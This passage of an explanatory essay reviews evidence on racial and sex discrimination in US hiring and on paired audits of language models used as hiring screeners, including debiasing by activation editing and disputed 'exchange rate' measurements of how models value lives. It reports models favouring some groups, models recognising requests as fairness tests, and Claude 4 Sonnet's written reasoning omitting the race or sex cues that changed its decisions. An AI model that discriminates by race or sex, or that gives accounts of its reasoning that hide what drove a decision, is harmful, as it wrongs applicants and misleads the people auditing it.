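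An average can also hide employers who discriminate in opposite directions. Companies contacted men and women at nearly the same rate overall, but some favoured men and others favoured women, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between companies. One clothing retailer discriminated against men clearly enough for Kline and colleagues to identify it with confidence, and it discriminated against Black applicants too. Companies also varied in how strongly they preferred white names, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. But the results are consistent with none of the 108 companies favouring Black names. If a sizeable minority of these companies had been turning away white applicants for entry-level jobs, an experiment this large would probably have detected it.

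For entry-level hiring at large American companies, these experiments refute the belief that white people face more discrimination than Black people, which Norton and Sommers' white respondents held on average. They have much less bearing on the more common view that white people face at least some discrimination. Nearly all the applications went to jobs that don't require a degree or much experience, whereas most complaints about diversity programmes concern selective universities, professional posts and promotions.

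### Evidence that white applicants did worse

The best-documented case is Harvard. Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, sued the university and obtained its admissions records, which the economist Peter Arcidiacono analysed as the group's expert witness. He ranked applicants by grades and test scores, leaving out recruited athletes, children of alumni and staff, and applicants of special interest to the dean. In the top tenth, Harvard admitted about 56% of Black applicants, 31% of Hispanic applicants, 15% of white applicants and 13% of Asian American applicants. Unlike a paired test, these disparities don't isolate the effect of race, because applicants with the same grades may differ in their essays or achievements. But Harvard openly considered race and defended doing so, so both sides agreed that a preference existed and disagreed about its size and whether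 it was lawful. The Supreme Court ruled against the university in 2023.

The same records show a large advantage for some white applicants. More than 43% of the white students Harvard admitted were athletes, children of alumni or staff, or on the dean's list, compared with fewer than 16% of the admitted Black, Hispanic or Asian American students. Arcidiacono and two colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of those white students would have been rejected without that status. The disadvantage therefore fell on white applicants without that status, and at least as heavily on Asian Americans, whom Musk's post also named.

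Many people also suspect that academic hiring disfavors white men, but the experimental evidence is limited and mixed. In 2015 Wendy Williams and Stephen Ceci asked 873 professors to rank hypothetical candidates for a post in science, engineering or social science. The professors preferred women to equally qualified men by about two to one, which is evidence of a disadvantage for men, but the experiment didn't vary race. In 2020 Asia Eaton and colleagues sent professors of biology and physics the same CV under names that suggested different races. The physicists rated white and Asian candidates as more hireable than Black and Hispanic ones. Neither experiment involved real hiring, and professors may judge candidates differently when they know researchers will read their answers than when they have to work with the person hired.

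Most of the remaining evidence comes from lawsuits. One of the largest concerns a 2014 change in how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose air traffic controllers. Until then, graduates of its college training programme who passed an aptitude test could apply through a separate track. The FAA replaced this with a single process that began with a 62-question "biographical assessment" and eliminated applicants who failed it. According to the plaintiffs, as reported in Ryan (2026), *FAA Reaches $68.8 Million Settlement in DEI-Related Hiring Lawsuit*, applicants got 15 points if their lowest high school grade was in science and 10 if they had been out of work for three years, but only 2 for a pilot's certificate and none for being a qualified tower operator. The plaintiffs also said that fewer than 14% of about 4,000 graduates passed. Andrew Brigida, who brought the suit, said he had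 a perfect score on the aptitude test but failed the questionnaire.

The plaintiffs alleged that the FAA designed the assessment to raise the number of Black controllers at the expense of everyone else. The agency denied wrongdoing. Its lawyers argued that the old test was useless for screening because more than 95% of test-takers passed, and that one process for everybody was fairer and more efficient. On 30 November 2026 the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle, reportedly for $68.8 million, of which at least $57 million would go to more than 1,000 plaintiffs. A judge still has to approve the deal.

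A settlement doesn't establish that the plaintiffs were right, and a scoring system this odd could have come from either a plan or a badly validated test. But the case does show a limit of paired tests. The alleged discrimination was in the choice of questions, so if the FAA scored the same answers the same way for everyone, an auditor who submitted identical questionnaires under a Black name and a white name would have found no difference.

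The allegations against Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor, describe differential treatment more directly. In 2021 the company began giving the top 20% of its employees a pay rise and better chances of promotion. It checked managers' nominations for statistical outliers by race and sex, and asked managers to review any lists it flagged. Officially, managers were to justify their choices by merit alone. The Justice Department claimed that in practice staff pressed managers to take white employees off the lists and add members of racial minorities. In November 2026 Lockheed agreed to pay $29.5 million, including $7.5 million for more than 1,000 employees, without admitting liability (Olson, 2026, *Lockheed Martin to pay $29.5 million to settle federal claims*). IBM, Deloitte and Accenture have made similar settlements.

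The settlement makes it more likely that white employees at Lockheed lost bonuses because of their race, but it doesn't reliably show how many. The accusation is specific and came from Tim Booher, a former vice president who was in a position to know. But he also stood to gain, and will receive $4.4 million under a law that rewards whistleblowers. Lockheed had reasons to pay even if it thought it would win, because it depends on federal contracts and the law the government used allows for extensive damages.

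Some scholars doubt that such cases show a wider pattern. David Glasgow, whose centre at New York University tracks lawsuits over diversity programmes, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he had seen individual instances but no "systematic evidence that white men are being discriminated against". He pointed out that white men are still overrepresented among chief executives and in Congress. Pincus makes a similar argument from earnings, noting that Black graduates earn 81% of what white graduates do.

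These disparities don't measure differential treatment, and most of today's chief executives began their careers decades before the programmes in question. If earnings gaps showed discrimination, the fact that Asian American graduates earn 119% of what white graduates do would show discrimination against white people, which Pincus doesn't conclude. The disparities do make it implausible that American institutions as a whole favour Black people over white people by a wide margin, but they are fully consistent with particular programmes doing so.

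### Charges at the federal employment commission

A worker who believes an employer has discriminated against her can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law in private workplaces. UMass Amherst's *Who Files Discrimination Charges* puts the rate of race discrimination charges per 100,000 workers for 2012 to 2016 at 195 for Black workers, 19 for Asian workers, 7 for Hispanic workers and 1 for white workers.

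If this figure measured discrimination, Black workers would suffer it 195 times as often as white workers. Yet in the 2023 survey that Pincus cites, Black Americans were only 1.4 times as likely as white Americans to report discrimination in the past year. The survey covers trivial slights as well as lost jobs, and reasons other than race, but the two ratios differ so much that at least one must be a very poor measure of how often employers discriminate. UMass Amherst notes that fewer than 1% of people who experience discrimination file a charge. Because so few people file, a modest difference between groups in willingness to file can outweigh a difference in how often they experience discrimination.

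Even the difference in filing rates depends on which charges are counted. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Seek White Men for Hard-to-Prove Job Bias Cases* used data from the same years, analysed by the Massachusetts sociologist Donald Tomaskovic-Devey, and reported that white workers were half as likely as Hispanic workers to file charges and 90% less likely than Black workers. These differences are probably smaller because the figures include charges about age, disability and sex, which white workers file in much larger numbers than charges about race.

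Newer figures by race of the worker are hard to find. The EEOC reports that it received 88,201 new charges of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year, about the same as the year before. Race featured in over 34% of charges in 2024, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). But the tables listed in the EEOC's *Enforcement and Litigation Statistics* don't separate race-based charges by the race of the person filing, and the agency declined to give Bloomberg Law recent data on white men. Since the period covered by the old figures, Andrea Lucas, who has led the EEOC since January 2025, has publicly urged white men to bring complaints. If charges from white men have risen since, the rise may reflect her invitation, worse treatment by employers, or both.

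In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that anti-discrimination law applies equally to everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *White Men Learn the Hidden Cost of Suing for Discrimination* notes. The plaintiff, Marlean Ames, is a heterosexual woman who said her employer had passed her over in favour of gay colleagues, and the lower courts had demanded extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority. Outcomes at the EEOC don't suggest that it used to neglect white men's complaints, at least for sexual harassment, the only type of charge that Truthdig's *EEOC Goes to Bat for White Men* breaks down. White men who filed such charges got some benefit, such as money or a change in workplace practices, 21% of the time, compared with 29% for white women, 23% for Black women and 19% for Black men.

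Outcomes since 2025 reflect the agency's priorities more than employers' behaviour. The EEOC filed three lawsuits over race or national origin in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 14 in 2024 and 27 in 2023, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Filed a Record 10 Year Low Number of Suits*. Racial discrimination is unlikely to have fallen by nearly 90% in those two years. Two of the three suits alleged "reverse discrimination", a label that can cover bias against American workers in favour of foreign ones as well as bias against white people. In 2026 the agency filed about 97 substantive lawsuits on all subjects, by the law firm Littler's preliminary count (2026), or about one for every 900 charges it receives in a year.

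The handling of other charges has also changed. For *The EEOC Is Failing Workers While Hunting for Discrimination Claims*, Covert (2026) spoke to three people inside the agency and three employment lawyers, who described investigators closing many cases quickly to make time for the kinds Lucas wants to find. A Black care worker in Pennsylvania, for example, got a letter ending her case five days after an investigator had picked it up. The Nation, which published the article, is a left-wing magazine, and the EEOC describes its enforcement as "colorblind, merit-based, and evenhanded". If Covert's sources are right, a higher success rate for white workers than for Black workers in the next few years' figures would be weak evidence that white workers' charges had more merit.

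### Settings with and without measurements

The evidence covers a small and uneven part of American life.

| Setting | Evidence | Period | Who did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply to entry-level applicants at 108 large companies | Paired experiment | 2019 to 2021 | Black applicants |
| Admission to Harvard | Records from a lawsuit | Before the 2023 ruling | Asian American and white applicants without special status |
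| Screening of air traffic controllers | Settled lawsuit | 2014 | Applicants who weren't Black, according to the plaintiffs |
| Bonuses at Lockheed Martin | Settled federal claim | From 2021 | White employees, according to the government |

Only the first row comes from an experiment, which used fictitious applicants and measured only employers' first replies. Kline and colleagues point out that a company might treat applicants equally at that stage and discriminate later, or discriminate only among applicants whose qualifications differ from those of the fictitious ones. Fictitious applicants can't be interviewed, do the job or be considered for promotion. Senior posts are hard to test even at the first stage, because recruiters often know the field and can check a candidate's history. Researchers have to rely on company records to study promotions, bonuses, layoffs and executive hiring,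 and companies rarely release those records unless a court or regulator makes them.

In July 2026 the EEOC moved to end a 60-year-old rule requiring tens of thousands of employers to report the demographic make-up of their workforce each year (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The reports show disparities rather than differential treatment, but federal agencies have used employment data to decide which companies to investigate. Without the reports, companies that disfavour Black or white workers would be harder to find.

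Whether a belief exceeds measured discrimination depends on the setting it is about. Someone who thinks that large retailers turn away white applicants for entry-level jobs because of their race is probably mistaken, but someone who thought in 2015 that Harvard held white applicants without special connections to a higher academic standard than Black applicants was right. A white manager who thinks his company passes over white people for promotion may be right or wrong, and he can't determine which from the résumé experiments or the national surveys.

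## What paired tests of language models find

A developer is better placed than that manager because it can run paired tests on its own model. Economists who test employers wait weeks for replies and can't send the same recruiter an identical application twice without raising suspicion. A language model responds in seconds and retains nothing from the first application when it processes the second. Gao and colleagues used this to repeat Kline and colleagues' experiment as closely as they could, with models in place of employers.

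### Fourteen models and one hiring question

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real entry-level vacancies at large American companies and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. They instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to give the candidate a phone interview. The model saw one candidate at a time, so it couldn't compare the two members of a pair. The comparison of men with women used 48,048 pairs and thirteen of the fourteen models.

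In the table, a positive gap means that the model favoured white or male names, and parentheses mark gaps small enough to be chance.

| Model | Candidates advanced (race test) | White minus Black, pp | Men minus women, pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
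| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | (−0.03) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

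GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names. It advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. It gave both candidates the same answer in the other 22,628 pairs, so the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly what Kline and colleagues found among employers. The model advanced 91% of candidates overall. It rejected roughly 10% of Black-named candidates and 8% of white-named ones, so a Black-named candidate was about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

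McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, shows whether chance could explain a split like 953 to 443. It ignores the pairs with matching answers and treats each of the others as a coin toss. If names made no difference, 1,396 tosses should come out at about 698 each way, and chance would seldom move either count by more than 40. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the test statistic is

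(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

where subtracting 1 is a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers. For GPT-3.5-turbo this gives 509²/1,396, or about 186. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it can't plausibly explain this one. For GPT-5.4-mini the counts are 871 and 904, and the statistic is 32²/1,775, or about 0.6. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, which isn't quite true when four of them share a vacancy, but Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they allowed for this.

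Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Testing fourteen models raises the chance of a false positive. After correcting for this, seven of the nine results remain statistically significant, but the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are too weak to do so. In the comparison of men and women, ten of the twelve later models favoured women, although the result for Gemma 4 is also weak.

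### Whether newer models are fairer

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained away a bias towards white people, then overshot, and have recently moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, with a race gap that went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But the newest model in the panel, GLM-5.1 from April 2026, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, and the claim about older models depends on GPT-3.5-turbo alone.

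Earlier audits don't show a consistent starting point either. Alejandro Salinas and colleagues (2024) found that models gave less favourable advice about people with names associated with minorities and women, and the least favourable about those with Black women's names. According to the review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Haozhe An and colleagues (2024) found that hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, though the pattern changed with the prompt. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic found favouritism towards women and minorities in 2023. So either models from the same period favoured different groups, or the same kind of model did so under different tests.

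Gao and colleagues also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and they suggest that one feature of post-training causes both. This pattern also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, favoured women far more than any other model but showed no clear racial gap. So a developer that finds its model treats Black and white candidates alike still has to test how it treats men and women.

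### No average gap, but many changed decisions

GPT-5.4-mini has the best result on race in the table, yet it gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), a higher share than GPT-3.5-turbo (5.8%). In 904 of those pairs it rejected the white-named candidate and accepted the Black-named one, and in the other 871 it did the reverse. Either set of examples, published alone, would look like strong evidence of bias, although the model favours neither group.

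Some of these changes may have nothing to do with names. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the results of two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, vary when the same task is repeated. The models scored 572 real CVs against job descriptions in eleven occupations, in seven identical runs. In a typical run, GPT-6 Luna's five-person shortlists left out 30% of the candidates who belonged on them based on their average scores. For GPT-6.1 Sol the figure was 18%.

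They then added a line to each CV that gave a name or stated the candidate's sex, ethnicity or region of origin. The line had no statistically significant effect on either model's scores or ranks. Between 25% and 50% of candidates dropped off GPT-6 Luna's shortlists after the change, and between 4% and 15% dropped off GPT-6.1 Sol's, but rerunning the task with the same CVs had displaced about as many. An auditor who ran each version once and counted the displaced candidates would have mistaken this variation between runs for a serious bias.

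Noise can also hide a real bias. The same study included JEV, a cheaper kind of model that returns probabilities instead of text and gives almost the same answer every time. JEV scored Black names 0.24 points higher than white names on a 100-point scale, and Asian names 0.11 points lower. These differences are statistically significant but too small to matter much. GPT-6 Luna's scores varied about eight times as much from run to run, so the study could easily have missed a bias of the same size in that model.

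### The same models on other tasks

Gao and colleagues' results concern a single decision, and a model that favours one group in that decision may favour another in a different one. GPT-4o-mini advanced women more often than men, by 1.85 percentage points. But when asked to estimate salaries in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), it gave the male version of the same candidate $899 more on average. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and gave them to five models, most of them fairly old. Under the study's main instruction, every model gave men higher estimates, by between 1% and 2.8%.

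Part of that gap comes from wording. The male versions described a "technical lead" and the female ones a "people manager". People often describe men and women this way, but the phrases could also suggest different jobs. In a smaller test with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues used the same description for both sexes and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Three of four models still gave men more when told to act as an ordinary recruiter, and one of four did when told to act as a senior expert.

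Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found bias both for and against women in one experiment. The models they tested were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, but most of them offered her less money. The overall difference in pay was under 3 cents on the dollar. The experiment comes from a 2024 thesis and tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so it provides little evidence about current products. It does show how complaints that a model is unfair to men and that it is unfair to women can both be correct.

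The wording of a job advert can matter as much as the task. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, six small models rated how well a job suited a candidate, from 1 to 10. Each advert had two versions, one that stressed equal opportunity and one that used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which the study treats as coded exclusion.

| Role and advert | White | Black |
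|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, equal-opportunity wording | 7.16 | 8.45 |
| Recruiter, coded wording | 6.16 | 6.25 |
| Job-seeker, equal-opportunity wording | 8.11 | 8.48 |
| Job-seeker, coded wording | 7.42 | 6.88 |

When the models acted as recruiters, they gave white candidates the lowest score of any group under both wordings. The paper's abstract says that coded wording "suppresses non-White recruiter scores", and it did lower Black candidates' scores the most, but it mostly removed an advantage they had under the other wording. The order reversed only when the models played job-seekers and rated their own interest, which was lower for Black personas than for white ones. The study used just twenty pairs of adverts, and every model was small enough to run on a home computer.

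Sex showed a similar pattern. Women scored slightly higher than men on adverts with words like "collaborative" (7.53 against 7.11) and slightly lower on adverts with words like "competitive" (6.72 against 6.85). An employer could therefore change which sex its screening model scores higher by changing a few adjectives in its adverts.

The format of the question also affects which bias a test finds. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten leading models, mostly to measure gender stereotypes about occupations. When the models had to choose between equal candidates, they mostly chose women. When they wrote freely or had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, they mostly followed the usual male stereotypes. The same split appeared for social class, where the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 forced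 hiring decisions.

The ten tests also did not rank the models consistently from most to least biased. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and got 0.07, below the average of 0.12 for random rankings. Because the calculation covered only nine models and eight of the tests, it rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement. A company may truthfully advertise its model as the least biased on one benchmark, but that ranking may not hold on others.

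### Larger models, and models that recognise a test

Most of the models in Gao and colleagues' panel are small or cheap versions. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five bigger or newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. They placed 40 names on 12 applications in each field and asked the models to rate each application from 1 to 5, accept or reject it, and rank applications four at a time.

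None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The racial gap in hiring decisions was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that excludes an average gap of 1 percentage point. The models rated job candidates with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names, but after the correction this difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen3.5, one of the five models tested, showed no clear gap in ratings, although it favoured Black names by 1.04 percentage points in Gao and colleagues' test. The two tests used different applications, names and instructions, so each result could be right for its own setting.

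A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial biases to the rankings. They recovered a large one almost exactly (0.48 against a true 0.50) but couldn't reliably distinguish the smallest ones from zero. Models also ranked candidates higher just for being listed first. The estimated effect was about twice the largest one for race or sex, though the margin of error is too wide to be sure that it was bigger.

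The researchers also asked the models to describe the purpose of each request. When four identical applications appeared under four names, the models described the request in their own words as a fairness test 89% of the time, and they ranked the candidates equal every time. Equal ranks are the correct answer for identical applications. The models also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby, and they described those requests as fairness tests just as often. The equal ranks therefore don't show that the models were hiding prejudice. When the applications differed in quality, only 2% of the descriptions mentioned fairness, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on the rankings of those applications.

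One of their own checks shows how easily an audit can produce a false alarm. When they reworded the instructions, Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points because a scheduling error had put them on weaker applications more often. Once both groups had the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. A critic who had run only the flawed version would have seen a clear difference in a large sample and wrongly concluded that the model penalized Black names.

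### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. One Anthropic card lists three tests under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). BBQ describes a situation in too little detail to answer a question about it, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype instead of saying that it can't tell.

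Guey and colleagues found that leading models now nearly always give BBQ's neutral answer, so the test barely distinguishes between them. But most of those models showed clear leanings when they had to choose between job candidates, though Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose. A good BBQ score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat applicants.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists a single bias test, called first-person fairness, which compares ChatGPT's answers to users with different names. The study behind it, OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, covered 66 tasks, two genders and four racial groups, including white users. Because the test measures how ChatGPT treats the person using it, it is more relevant than a hiring test to a user who complains about the answers he gets, but less relevant to a job applicant who never talks to the model. OpenAI also acknowledges that many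 users never give their names.

Neither card lists a paired hiring test under bias. Other cards are even less informative. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that the model performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 in an area that combines bias with child safety and other subjects. This is some reassurance that nothing got much worse, but it doesn't show whether either model favors white or Black applicants.

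### What a name leaves out

Names are an imperfect signal of race because they also suggest class, age and nationality, and a model may respond to those instead. Kline and colleagues found little sign that class explained their results, but they tested employers, not language models. Vohra and Ravikiran left out each of their forty names in turn and found that no single name changed their results much. This is a useful check, but it doesn't separate race from class if the two are correlated across the list.

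Paired tests that use names to signal race could miss hostility that appears only when a candidate is explicitly identified as white. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group of each candidate. The models correctly identified Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab candidates at least 98.5% of the time but white candidates only 8% of the time, mostly because the models answered that they couldn't tell. If other models read white names the same way, a test that compares Black names with white ones compares candidates the model identifies as Black with candidates whose race it doesn't identify.

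Studies that state race outright have tended to find larger gaps, including the study of job adverts and the one by Wang and colleagues described earlier. They also differ from the name tests in other ways, and real applicants rarely write their race at the top of a CV. Ul Haq and colleagues tried both methods on the same CVs and found little difference in how JEV treated Black and white candidates. An auditor can use both methods with little extra effort, and should when the complaint is about how a model treats people explicitly identified as white.

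The prompts also differ from real use. Gao and colleagues gave the models each vacancy's company, title, place and date, but no job description, so the models had to assess candidates without the job's requirements. The share of candidates advanced ranged from 13% to 91%. An employer filling one post would adjust the system to produce the number of interviews it wanted, and the gap between groups may be quite different when one in ten candidates passes than when nearly everyone does.

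Gao and colleagues, as well as Vohra and Ravikiran, also switched off reasoning (the working-out that many models do before they answer) wherever the provider allowed it. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it on for two models, the small advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. This is encouraging, but it is a single exploratory result that covers only hiring.

### Adding a real company

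Karvonen and Marks found that reasoning does not reliably remove the gaps that appear when prompts include realistic details. All of their prompts included an instruction not to discriminate, which seemed to work when the prompts were simple. When the researchers added details about Meta, Mistral Small's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points.

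Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the gap disappear. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but deleting that language left the gap about the same, so they don't know the cause.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the influence of race or sex. In one setting, changing the signal of race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned either one. To answer a complaint, a developer has to change the name and run the case again several times, because the model's explanation can look unobjectionable even when race or sex affected the decision.

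### Removing the bias inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gap by editing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each word at every layer of its network. They first averaged the activations for texts about Black people and, separately, for texts about white people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* along which the model seems to represent race. They then found the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction.

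Whenever the model later reads a résumé, the edit replaces each activation *v* with

*v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

The term *v* · *u* measures how far the activation lies along the race direction. Subtracting the difference between this value and *b* moves every candidate to the same midpoint along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex.

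This edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1, in four models whose internals are public. When the only clue to race was a college, the models had favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The edit removed most of that preference, even though the researchers had derived the edit from texts that signalled race in other ways. It also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

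The developer can make this edit, but an employer that rents the model over the internet can't, because it has no access to the activations. The method also removes only the differences that someone has thought to look for. Karvonen and Marks edited one direction for Black and white and one for male and female, which would not specifically help a Chinese or a disabled applicant.

### Claude's results and what they imply

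Five Claude models appear in these tests, which makes it possible to check part of Musk's charge against the company's products.

| Model and test | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, Gao and colleagues | No clear gap | Favoured women by 5.80 pp |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gao and colleagues | Favoured Black names by 0.70 pp | Favoured women by 0.41 pp |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Karvonen and Marks, in one realistic setting | Favoured Black candidates by 10 to 11 pp | Favoured women by 10 to 11 pp |
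| Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Not tested | Scored women higher |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Vohra and Ravikiran | No clear gap | No clear gap in the five models combined |

Where a Claude model showed a gap in these tests, white or male candidates did worse. This gives some support to the part of the charge about white people and men, although the gaps range from under 1 to 11 percentage points and other companies' models showed similar gaps. The tests don't support the part about Asians, since Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap between Asian and white names. None of the five tests varied sexual orientation.

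The tests used different methods, so the table doesn't show that Claude improved between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5. Sonnet 4 also looked fair on Karvonen and Marks's simple prompts but not on their realistic ones, and nobody in these studies tested Sonnet 5 on the realistic prompts.

Which group does worse depends on the model, the task and the prompt. Experiments with employers found that they favour white names, but only one of the fourteen models Gao and colleagues tested did the same. Results from those fourteen models suggest that current models favour women, but GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates did not. A developer that receives a complaint, whoever makes it, therefore has to run the model on the task the complaint describes.

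## Disputed measurements of how models value lives

Some complaints of anti-white bias rest on measurements. In October 2025, the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person from terminal illness one eighth as much as saving a Black person. The online magazine Pirate Wires published the results under the headline "AI: White Lives Don't Matter". Anyone can repeat the test, but people dispute what it measures.

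### How choices become exchange rates

Arctotherium used a method from *Utility Engineering* (2025), a paper led by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or receiving $5,000, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated most questions ten times and put the options in both orders, because some models tend to pick the same letter whatever it stands for.

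They then searched for scores that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome *x* has an average score *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ[(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Scores of this kind fitted the choices of larger models better, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have coherent values.

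To compare lives, they varied the number of people saved, *N*, and fitted a curve to the scores for each group:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*.

Here *b* is the score for saving one person in the group, and *a* is how quickly the score rises as more of its members are saved. The exchange rate is the number of people in one group whose score equals that of one person in another. For GPT-4o, *Utility Engineering* gives rates of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life and ten Christian lives to one atheist life.

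These ratios depend heavily on *a*. If two groups share the same *a*, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (the difference in *b*)/*a*. For example, two models might each choose to save one Black person over one white person 68% of the time. With variances of 0.5, this implies a difference in *b* of about 0.46. The exchange rate is then 1.6 white lives to one Black life for a model with an *a* of 1, and 10 to one for a model with an *a* of 0.2. Both models favour Black people equally often when the numbers are equal, but the second model's choices depend much less on how many people it saves. That would be a serious flaw in a model that makes medical decisions, but it is different from racial bias, and a headline ratio combines the two.

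Arctotherium applied the method to newer models and to race, sex and immigration status.

| Model | White lives equal to one life from another group |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 (Black), 18 (South Asian) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 (Black), 17 (South Asian) |
| GPT-5 | About 20 (any other group tested) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 | Close to GPT-5's result |
| Grok 4 Fast | About 1 |

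Every model preferred saving women to saving men. One woman was worth about 1.5 men to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.35 men to GPT-5 Mini. Only Grok 4 Fast valued lives almost equally across both race and sex. Arctotherium thought that xAI had done this deliberately and doubted that the other companies had intended their models' results. Arctotherium later reported that most models also favored gay and transgender people over straight and cisgender people.

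### A choice or a piece of news

The original paper had already drawn detailed criticism. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, reran its code and argued that the models might not be interpreting the question as Mazeika and colleagues assumed. If option A is that 600 Christians recover from a terminal illness and option B is that 500 Muslims do, the prompt does not specify that the Muslims die if the model chooses A. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the better one.

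News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is simply good, but the same news from the United States may be a sign that malaria is spreading there. A model could therefore reasonably find the American news less welcome without valuing American lives less. Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that his prompts concerned terminal illness, which exists everywhere, so the news would have no such implications.

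That reply is fairly convincing for countries, and more so for race, since terminal illness is common among both white and Black people. But the prompt is about the "implied state of the world", so a model might associate the recovery of Black patients with fairer access to health care, and prefer that world for a reason unrelated to the worth of white lives.

To test the objection, nostalgebraist rewrote the options so that each one stated who was saved and who died. GPT-4o's preferences became much weaker.

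| GPT-4o | As published | Rerun, original wording | Rerun, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | About 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | About 10 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| American lives equal to one Nigerian life | About 20 | 12 | 2 |

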